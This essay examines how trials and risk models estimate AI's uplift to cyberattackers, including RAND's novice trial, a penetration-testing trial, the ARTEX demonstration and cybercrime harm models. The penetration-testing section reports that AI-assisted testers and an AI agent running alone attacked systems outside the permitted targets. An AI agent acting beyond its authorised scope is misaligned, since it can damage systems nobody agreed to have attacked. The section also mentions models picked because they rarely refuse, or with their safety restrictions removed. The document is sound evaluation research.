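Novices with AI were 2.2 times as fast, but that figure covers only those who completed a challenge. Random assignment made the full groups comparable, but not necessarily the finishers, because AI can affect who finishes.

Suppose each group of a trial has 40 novices. Without AI, only the eight most capable finish, each in four hours. With AI, the eight most capable finish in two hours, and another eight, who would otherwise have failed, finish in six. The average time among finishers is four hours in both groups, so AI appears to have saved no time, although it halved the time of the most capable people and doubled the number of finishers.

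Comparing only the people who finish can also overstate AI's help. Suppose that without AI, five people finish in three hours and five finish in seven hours, for an average of five hours. With AI, the faster five still take three hours, but the slower five follow bad advice and run out of time. The average among finishers drops to three hours, so AI seems to make people 1.7 times as fast, even though it helped nobody and stopped five people from finishing.

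A better method is to compare the share of everyone in each group who has finished by each hour. In the first example, eight people with AI and nobody without it have finished after two hours, and 16 with AI and eight without it have finished after six. The RAND results may resemble this example, since more novices finished the easiest chain with AI. If the extra finishers were slow, the figure of 2.2 understates how much time AI saved the others.

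### Newer models and more skilled people

Newer models have since overtaken those in the RAND trial. In June 2026, less than a month after the trial was published, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reported a test of Anthropic's Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, on the same challenges. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers gave it simple instructions with no real cyber knowledge and stepped in only when a program got stuck.

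This follow-up had no new control group, but the earlier trial had shown how people without AI did on the same challenges. For the harder chains, which almost nobody had completed, the difference is too large to be due to chance. The results still call for caution, because one model used progress that another had left on the target and so did not start from scratch. Also, RAND's researchers operated Claude Code, and novices might do worse, if only because some would struggle to install it.

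Reusing the same challenges made the comparison possible. Because trials are slow, reuse is also a practical way to keep results up to date. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 16 people with experience of such trials, lists standard task libraries among the emerging solutions.

#### A trial with penetration testers

Companies hire penetration testers to break into their systems and report the weaknesses. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, recruited 40 people with penetration testing experience and matched them into 20 pairs, mainly by that experience. They randomly chose one person in each pair to have access to AI. Everyone had eight hours to attack their own copy of the same simulated company network. The AI was Claude Code running a Chinese model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which the researchers chose partly because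 it rarely refused such work. They also ran it once without a human partner.

| Result | 20 people with AI | 20 people without AI | AI alone, one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, weighted by severity | 66 | 27 | 76 |
| Average number of confirmed weaknesses | 15.3 | 5.6 | 22 |
| Got into the internal network | 13 | 3 | no |
| Acted outside the permitted targets | 15 | 2 | yes |

In 18 of the 20 pairs, the person with AI got the higher score. 65 percent of people with AI reached the internal network, compared with 15 percent of those without it. The 50-point gap has a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 24 to 76 points if we ignore the pairing. Twenty people per group were enough to detect an effect this large.

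The result may depend heavily on this particular network. Of the 13 people with AI who got into the internal network, 12 entered through the same application. If the builders had left out the flaw in that application, the gap might have been much smaller, although the AI might have found another route. Two of the three people who got in without AI used a gateway. Only one person with AI told the AI to attack that gateway, and the attempt failed. Someone without AI got the highest individual score.

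Yu and colleagues suggest that people and AI together made progress that neither could easily make alone. The comparison with unaided people supports this, but the AI was tested alone only once, so its failure to reach the internal network is weak evidence about what it can do. Seven of the 20 people with AI also failed to reach it. If the AI alone had their 65 percent chance of success, it would fail 35 percent of the time.

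Experts also rejected more of the weaknesses reported by people with AI as false or duplicate, 25.5 percent compared with 19 percent for people without it. More people with AI also went outside the permitted targets, despite clear instructions. Criminals ignore permission anyway, but an agent that goes beyond its intended targets may alert defenders or damage systems the criminal did not mean to attack.

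This trial found a larger effect than RAND's, but the two differed in more than their participants' expertise. Yu and colleagues also used a newer model, an agent instead of a chatbot, and a measure of success that did not require completing a whole attack. Any of these could explain the larger effect, so comparing the two trials can't establish that AI helps experts more than novices.

### The ARTEX demonstration

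In November 2026 the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre published a test of ARTEX, an AI hacking tool whose developer had put it online in July. YAC News' *AI tool ARTEX hacked GitLab in 35 minutes, Dutch NCSC says* (2026) reports that ARTEX took over a server running GitLab, a program for storing source code, in about 35 minutes and for about €2. The agency ran the tool with a version of the Chinese model GLM 5.3 that had no safety restrictions. In another test, ARTEX defaced a training website built with deliberate flaws in about a minute.

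A single successful demonstration is good evidence that the tool can take over such a server, but it does not show how much AI improved the attack. The GitLab version was two months old and had publicly known flaws. A person with a ready-made script might have taken the same 35 minutes, in which case AI saved no time, or two eight-hour days, in which case the tool was about 27 times as fast. The agency had no comparison group working without AI, so its figures fit either case.

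The 35 minutes also exclude the time before ARTEX had the GitLab version, which it struggled to identify. The €2 covers only the charge for running the model. The Dutch agency pointed out that it had tested one release of the tool with one model on two targets, and that results in real attacks were still mixed.

Such a test leaves out how quickly defenders respond, which may affect how long a real attack lasts. In September, an intruder broke into the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, a largely volunteer group that warns organisations about security flaws. Investigators concluded that the intruder had probably used ARTEX. The group's monitoring system raised an alarm about 15 minutes after the break-in, but no volunteer looked at it for more than seven hours. A quicker response might have ended the attack early, even with the attacker using the same tool.

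### When a trial result applies to real attackers

The people in a trial need to resemble the attackers in question. If skill is what matters most, an analyst can reweight the results:

average effect = (share of novices × effect on novices) + (share of technical attackers × effect on technical attackers)

Under RAND's estimates for the easiest chain, the average gain is 15.4 points if 80 percent of attackers are novices and 7.6 points if 20 percent are. The study did not include professional criminals or state hackers, so neither figure covers them. Random assignment also gives the average effect on everyone who receives AI, but outside a trial the people who benefit most are probably the most likely to use it.

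The conditions with and without AI also have to match choices that attackers really face. In a survey by Yu and colleagues, 159 of 167 people with penetration testing experience had used AI for that work in the past year. If the trial's participants were similar, many of those without AI were working without their usual tools. That comparison is suitable for estimating what would happen if attackers lost AI tomorrow, but it may exaggerate how much AI has helped people who already had good methods before it arrived.

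The practice task must also resemble the step that limits real attacks. Vaccaro and colleagues propose checking whether performance on one safe task predicts performance on similar ones before applying the results more widely. They give the example of requiring the prediction to explain more than 25 percent of the variation in results, which could still leave nearly three-quarters unexplained.

Later steps in an attack can shrink or reverse a gain that AI provides at an earlier one. Suppose AI raises the success rate at breaking in from 50 to 68 percent, and 5 percent of intruders then evade the defenders and get paid. Overall success rises from 2.5 to 3.4 percent, a gain of 0.9 percentage points instead of 18, although the proportional increase is still 36 percent. If AI-assisted intruders are easier to detect and only 3.5 percent of them get paid, overall success falls to 2.4 percent, slightly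 lower than without AI.

Finally, a trial fixes the number of attempts, while real attackers can make more when each costs only a few dollars. Each participant in the trial by Yu and colleagues also had a separate copy of the network. Real attackers compete for the same victims, so doubling everyone's success rate might not double losses. Sperisen and colleagues recommend adding active defenders to future tests, which would show whether the gains persist when defenders respond. Letting participants choose how many targets to attack would also provide evidence about whether they make more attempts with AI.

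## Models that turn capability scores into estimates of harm

A controlled trial can measure how much AI helps people with a task, but a company deciding whether to release a model needs to know how much damage attackers would do with it. Loss records arrive too late to inform that decision, and nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. Some analysts therefore estimate the harm in advance by combining a model's test scores with assumptions about who would use it and how.

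Businesses already estimate ordinary cyber risk in a similar way. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes FAIR, a method that splits a firm's cyber risk into parts and simulates them to estimate its expected annual loss. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) object that AI companies' capability thresholds measure only the source of the risk. They prefer the approach used in aviation, where American regulators require that failures that would prevent a safe landing happen less than once in a billion flight hours.

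### From hacking puzzles to dollars

A companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray et al., December 2025), applies the method to nine attack scenarios. Each combines a type of attacker, a type of target and a way in. In one, for example, an amateur uses phishing to redirect a small firm's invoice. The modellers chose only scenarios in which they expected AI to help the attacker noticeably, so an average across the nine would probably overstate AI's effect on cybercrime as a whole.

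The next step is to estimate the harm without AI. For ransomware attacks on small firms, the modellers started with about 700 affiliates, criminals who rent ransomware from its developers. They assumed that 200 of these were groups of about ten people. They then multiplied the 200 by the share that attack firms of the right size (40 percent), the share that both steal and encrypt data (40 percent) and the share that get in through a software flaw (29 percent), which left about ten groups.

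| Factor | Low | Most likely | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per group per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Average ransom per successful attack | $50,000 | $165,000 | $400,000 |
| Recovery cost per successful attack | $300,000 | $650,000 | $1.5m |

The average ransom is low because it includes the 70 percent of victims who pay nothing. The success rate is the product of the chances of passing each step, such as 60 percent for getting in and 50 percent for running malicious code, and comes to 6.4 percent. Multiplying the four factors gives the yearly harm:

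10 groups × 200 attempts × 0.064 × $0.8 million = $102 million

The modellers compared this baseline with outside data. If every affiliate earned as much per person as these groups, ransoms would total about $600 million a year, reasonably close to the $813 million that Chainalysis first reported for 2024.

#### Linking a score to a step in an attack

To account for AI, the modellers linked each factor to one of two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. Cybench contains puzzles from hacking contests, and BountyBench contains real flaws for which software makers had offered rewards. Estimators then judged what the factor would be if attackers had an AI that could solve a particular task and all the easier ones.

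Some links are natural, such as using BountyBench for breaking in through a software flaw, but others are weak. The modellers linked ransom size to Cybench, partly because some of its puzzles involve cryptography, though they acknowledge that ransom size probably has little to do with either benchmark. Neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, yet by the model's estimates, AI helped most in the amateur phishing scenario.

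A model's skills are also hard to reduce to a single level of difficulty. The best BountyBench result the modellers had found came from a system that solved five tasks, which they ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st out of 47, from easiest to hardest. They converted this into the ability to solve the 14 easiest tasks, although the system had failed most of those and solved three much harder ones.

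#### Nine experts and five imitations

The modellers approached 43 cybersecurity experts. Nine agreed to take part, and all of them worked on the small-firm ransomware scenario. For every factor and task, each expert gave a best guess and the lowest and highest plausible values, and said how confident they were that the true value lay within that range. They then discussed their reasons online and revised their estimates.

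Much of the disagreement was about what limits criminals, which can't be determined from a benchmark score. Some experts thought technical skill was not the main barrier to becoming an affiliate, since the ransomware group LockBit had demanded a deposit of one bitcoin from applicants. Others expected newcomers to skip the affiliate system and reuse old ransomware code.

For the other eight scenarios, the modellers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to make the estimates. They prompted it to answer as five different specialists, such as a malware analyst, and one human expert reviewed the answers for implausible values. On the small-firm scenario, which human experts also estimated, the AI's probabilities were within 6 percent of the experts' on average. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 percent lower, and the experts' estimates could produce an increase in total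 harm more than ten times as large as the AI's. If the same gap exists in the other eight scenarios, their results are far below what experts would have given. The experts may also be wrong, since one of them gave a value about a third of the baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account.

#### Simulation and results

A computer then draws a value for each factor from the estimators' ranges, multiplies the values and repeats this 100,000 times, a procedure called Monte Carlo simulation. For ransomware attacks on small firms, with attackers using the best AI of late 2025, 90 percent of the results based on the AI estimator's ranges fell between $8.8 million and $1.75 billion a year. The top of that range is about 200 times the bottom.

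The most likely result was $103 million, almost the same as the $102 million baseline. The $1 million difference doesn't measure how much harm AI added, because the baseline figure multiplies single best guesses. Murray and colleagues judge AI's effect by comparing averages, which a few very high results can pull up. By that measure, AI raised expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios.

The paper also calculates how much AI changes the number of attacks:

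volume uplift = (attempts per actor with AI × actors with AI) ÷ (attempts per actor without AI × actors without AI)

With the most likely values for small-firm ransomware, this is (215 × 12) ÷ (200 × 10), or about 1.3. For an AI that could solve even the hardest tasks the modellers used, the same calculation gives about 2.2. Such an AI was hypothetical in 2025, but *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* reports that the best models were solving about 93 percent of Cybench by July 2026.

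#### Why AI appears to reduce espionage

In the espionage scenario, the modelled number of attacks fell when state hackers gained 2025 AI tools. Murray and colleagues give two reasons. The AI estimator's output included the argument that such tools would mislead or slow down experts who already worked well without them. Its ranges also tended to be narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's, which lowered the average.

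The second reason has nothing to do with espionage. The simulation treats the average of a quantity as

average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

Suppose the baseline for some quantity has a lowest value of 2, a most likely value of 10 and a highest value of 70, for an average of 18.7. An estimator who thinks AI will help might answer 6, 12 and 18, for an average of 12. The most likely value has risen by 20 percent, but the average has fallen by 36 percent because the highest value is much lower. The modelled fall is therefore poor evidence that AI reduces espionage. The same problem may also make the model understate AI's effect in other scenarios.

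### The $67.9 billion estimate for Mythos Preview

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, from July 2026, uses a simpler model without simulation. It divides an assumed $500 billion of yearly cybercrime damage among ten pathways, then estimates how much harm Claude Mythos Preview would add if the public could use it. The table combines the last four pathways.

| Pathway | Extra attempts | Success rate without AI | Success rate of the extra attempts | Added harm a year |
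|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing for passwords | 20% | 10% | 12% | $19.2bn |
| Simple malware | 15% | 10% | 12% | $7.2bn |
| Business email compromise | 15% | 17% | 20% | $15.0bn |
| Ransomware, small firms | 10% | 20% | 30% | $8.3bn |
| Ransomware or network takeover, large firms | 10% | 50% | 60% | $12.0bn |
| Data theft, large firms | 10% | 50% | 60% | $6.0bn |
| Elite and state-level attacks | 2–5% | 10–20% | 0.1–1% | $0.3bn |
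| Total | | | | $67.9bn |

The success rates for elite attacks fall because the model assumes that AI attracts less skilled newcomers, most of whom fail. The 60 percent figure for large firms comes from Mythos Preview's six successes in ten attempts at AISI's simulation The Last Ones. With so few attempts, the 95 percent interval runs from about 26 to 88 percent. That uncertainty alone would put the estimate for data theft between $2.6 billion and $8.8 billion.

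The cyber-range score has little effect on the total. An AI model that never completed the simulation would still add $49.9 billion in estimated harm, because most of the estimate comes from simple, high-volume crimes for which the modellers chose the numbers themselves.

#### Recalculating data theft

The $6 billion for data theft comes from multiplying four numbers:

10% extra attempts × 25,000 attempts a year × 0.60 × $4 million = $6 billion

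The paper also estimates the success rate a second way, by multiplying the chances of passing each step, and gets 8.4 percent. It takes those chances from the December model's small-firm scenario. The December model's own figure, 6.4 percent, is lower because it includes two more steps. The paper describes the sevenfold gap between 60 and 8.4 percent as an open question. Using 8.4 percent would reduce the added harm to $0.84 billion.

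However, that substitution changes the success rate only for the extra attempts and leaves existing attackers at 50 percent. The modellers chose the baseline numbers to add up to $500 billion, of which data theft makes up $50 billion. The same calculation can therefore be written as

added harm = $50 billion × 10% × (success rate of extra attempts ÷ success rate without AI)

The added harm depends on the ratio of the two rates. If the rate were 8.4 percent for everyone, the ratio would be 1 and the added harm would be $5 billion. The model also assumes that only the extra attempts use AI. If existing attackers used it too and also succeeded 60 percent of the time, harm from data theft would rise from $50 billion to $66 billion.

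The table applies these alternatives to three baselines for all cybercrime.

| Success rates for data theft | $100bn baseline | $500bn baseline | $1tn baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% for extra attempts, 50% for existing ones | $1.2bn | $6.0bn | $12.0bn |
| 8.4% for both | $1.0bn | $5.0bn | $10.0bn |
| 8.4% for extra attempts, 50% for existing ones | $0.17bn | $0.84bn | $1.7bn |
| 60% for both, once existing attackers use AI | $3.2bn | $16.0bn | $32.0bn |

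The three baselines come from the central estimate and 90 percent interval in *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026). GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* summarises the same research and divides the $500 billion into about $200 billion lost by individuals, $200 billion in costs to businesses and $100 billion spent on defence. The July model treats the defence spending as a loss from successful attacks, although it is a separate cost of crime. Excluding it would reduce the $6 billion to $4.8 billion.

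#### What crossing $1 billion means

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* compares its annual totals with $1 billion, a figure it takes from laws in California and New York. California's law applies that figure to property damage from a single incident, while the model adds up a year of separate crimes. Its $6 billion total for data theft, for example, is 1,500 thefts at $4 million each. The paper acknowledges this difference and uses $1 billion only as a rough reference point.

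The $1 billion threshold is also very low. It is 0.2 percent of the $500 billion baseline, so almost any tool that helped criminals in general would exceed it. The estimate for public access stays above $1 billion at all three baselines, and at the central one it would fall below that only if the assumed numbers of extra attempts were 68 times too high. Ordinary errors in those numbers would therefore not change the conclusion, but it could be wrong if AI-assisted attacks mostly replace other attacks or if defenders gain as much from AI as attackers do. The main estimate leaves out defenders' use of AI. In a separate calculation, the paper assumes that defenders prevent 75 percent of the added harm from the simpler crimes, which leaves $30.7 billion.

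### Measured inputs and judged ones

In both models, the AI's test score is a measurement, while most of the numbers that connect it to harm are judgements.

| Input | December 2025 model | July 2026 model |
|---|---|---|
| AI test scores | Measured | Measured |
| Harm without AI | Crime reports and surveys, combined with assumed shares | Survey-based total, which the modellers divided among pathways |
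| AI's effect on success rates | Estimates from nine experts for one scenario and from an AI for all nine | Cyber-range score for large firms, the modellers' judgement elsewhere |
| AI's effect on the number of attempts | The same experts and AI | The modellers' judgement |
| AI's effect on the loss per success | The same experts and AI | None assumed |
| Defenders' use of AI | Left out | Left out of the main estimate |

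Measurements could replace some of these judgements. For instance, the RAND trial by Aguirre and colleagues could inform estimates of how often unskilled attackers succeed, but not of how many people would take up crime.

Errors in the inputs multiply. If each of four factors could be wrong by a factor of two, the result could be wrong by a factor of 16. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the result would more typically be wrong by a factor of about four. But the errors are unlikely to be independent when the same person or AI estimates every factor, because an estimator who overrates AI will probably do so throughout. Small errors also compound along an attack chain. In the small-firm scenario, raising the probability of success at each of the nine uncertain steps by a tenth of its value would more than double the overall success rate, from 6.4 to about 15 percent.

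### Comparing the models with losses

Neither paper compares its estimate of AI's effect with losses that occurred afterwards. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* acknowledges that there is too little data on harm from AI to validate such models. The December scenarios are also hard to check because the modellers narrowed them to make estimation easier, and loss data rarely match such specific cases. For example, no public series covers ransomware attacks by ten-person groups that enter small firms through a software flaw and both steal and encrypt data.

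The baselines are easier to test, and the July model does much worse than the December one. Its two ransomware pathways total $155 billion a year before AI. In the December model, the total cost of an attack is about five times the average ransom. Applying that ratio to Chainalysis's $813 million in ransoms gives about $4 billion, and the July figure is nearly 40 times as large. The July model's ransomware share of the $500 billion is probably far too high. Some ransom payments go untraced, recovery may cost large firms relatively more, and one of the pathways includes network takeovers without ransomware, but these differences seem unlikely to explain the whole gap.

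That comparison is possible only because the paper published its numbers. Murray and colleagues warn readers not to base decisions on the exact figures, but their main defence of the approach is that publishing them lets experts find and correct the specific estimates they disagree with. A claim that AI will "significantly" increase cybercrime is also a guess, but critics can't tell how large an increase it means or prove it wrong. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) similarly argues for numerical thresholds, even uncertain ones, so that people know when they are getting close to them.

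This is a good argument for publishing the assumptions, but it doesn't make the resulting total reliable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that simplified risk scores can end debate too early, and a figure like $67.9 billion is easy to repeat without its assumptions. Someone also has to make the corrections. In a discussion of *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, the December modellers agreed that relying on two benchmarks was probably their main limitation, and said they were adding cyber ranges and incident trackers.

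### Scoring a forecast a year later

A forecaster who wants a fair test has to name a published series of losses and a date before the results are known. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* comes close, since it asked experts and forecasters for the probability that at least one worm attack would cause $10 billion or more in damage in 2026. But it asked them to assume that the ability to build such worms was widely available, and nobody can score their answers if it isn't. Similarly, the $67.9 billion estimate applies only if the public can use Mythos Preview.

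For a forecast in dollars, analysts can use an interval score, which penalises wide ranges and, much more heavily, ranges that miss. Because losses vary so much, it makes sense to measure both by ratios. For a 90 percent range, the score is

score = log₁₀(high ÷ low) + 20 × log₁₀(factor by which the outcome falls outside the range)

The second term is zero if the outcome is inside the range, and lower scores are better. Suppose a risk model forecasts that ransom payments in 2027 will be between $0.6 billion and $2.4 billion, while extending the past trend gives a range of $0.7 billion to $1.1 billion. If payments come to $0.9 billion, the risk model scores 0.60 and the trend scores 0.20, so the risk model has added nothing useful. If payments reach $1.5 billion, the risk model still scores 0.60, but the trend scores 2.9. Because early ransom totals tend to rise, analysts should score the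 forecasts again a year later.

One year of results would provide little evidence about either method, and even a long run of good scores would not show that AI caused the losses. Total losses are also too erratic to be a useful test. Even an extra $67.9 billion would raise the $500 billion baseline by only about 14 percent, while losses reported to the FBI grew by 26 percent in 2025 alone.

Forecasts of how losses will differ between crimes would be a better test of AI's effect. The December model implies that the AI of late 2025 should have increased losses from amateur phishing and email fraud much more than losses from ransomware at large firms, which it predicted would fall. Two insurers have since reported sharp rises in email fraud claims, which fits the forecast for that crime. To test the ransomware forecast, the same insurers would need to publish their ransomware claims by size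 of firm.
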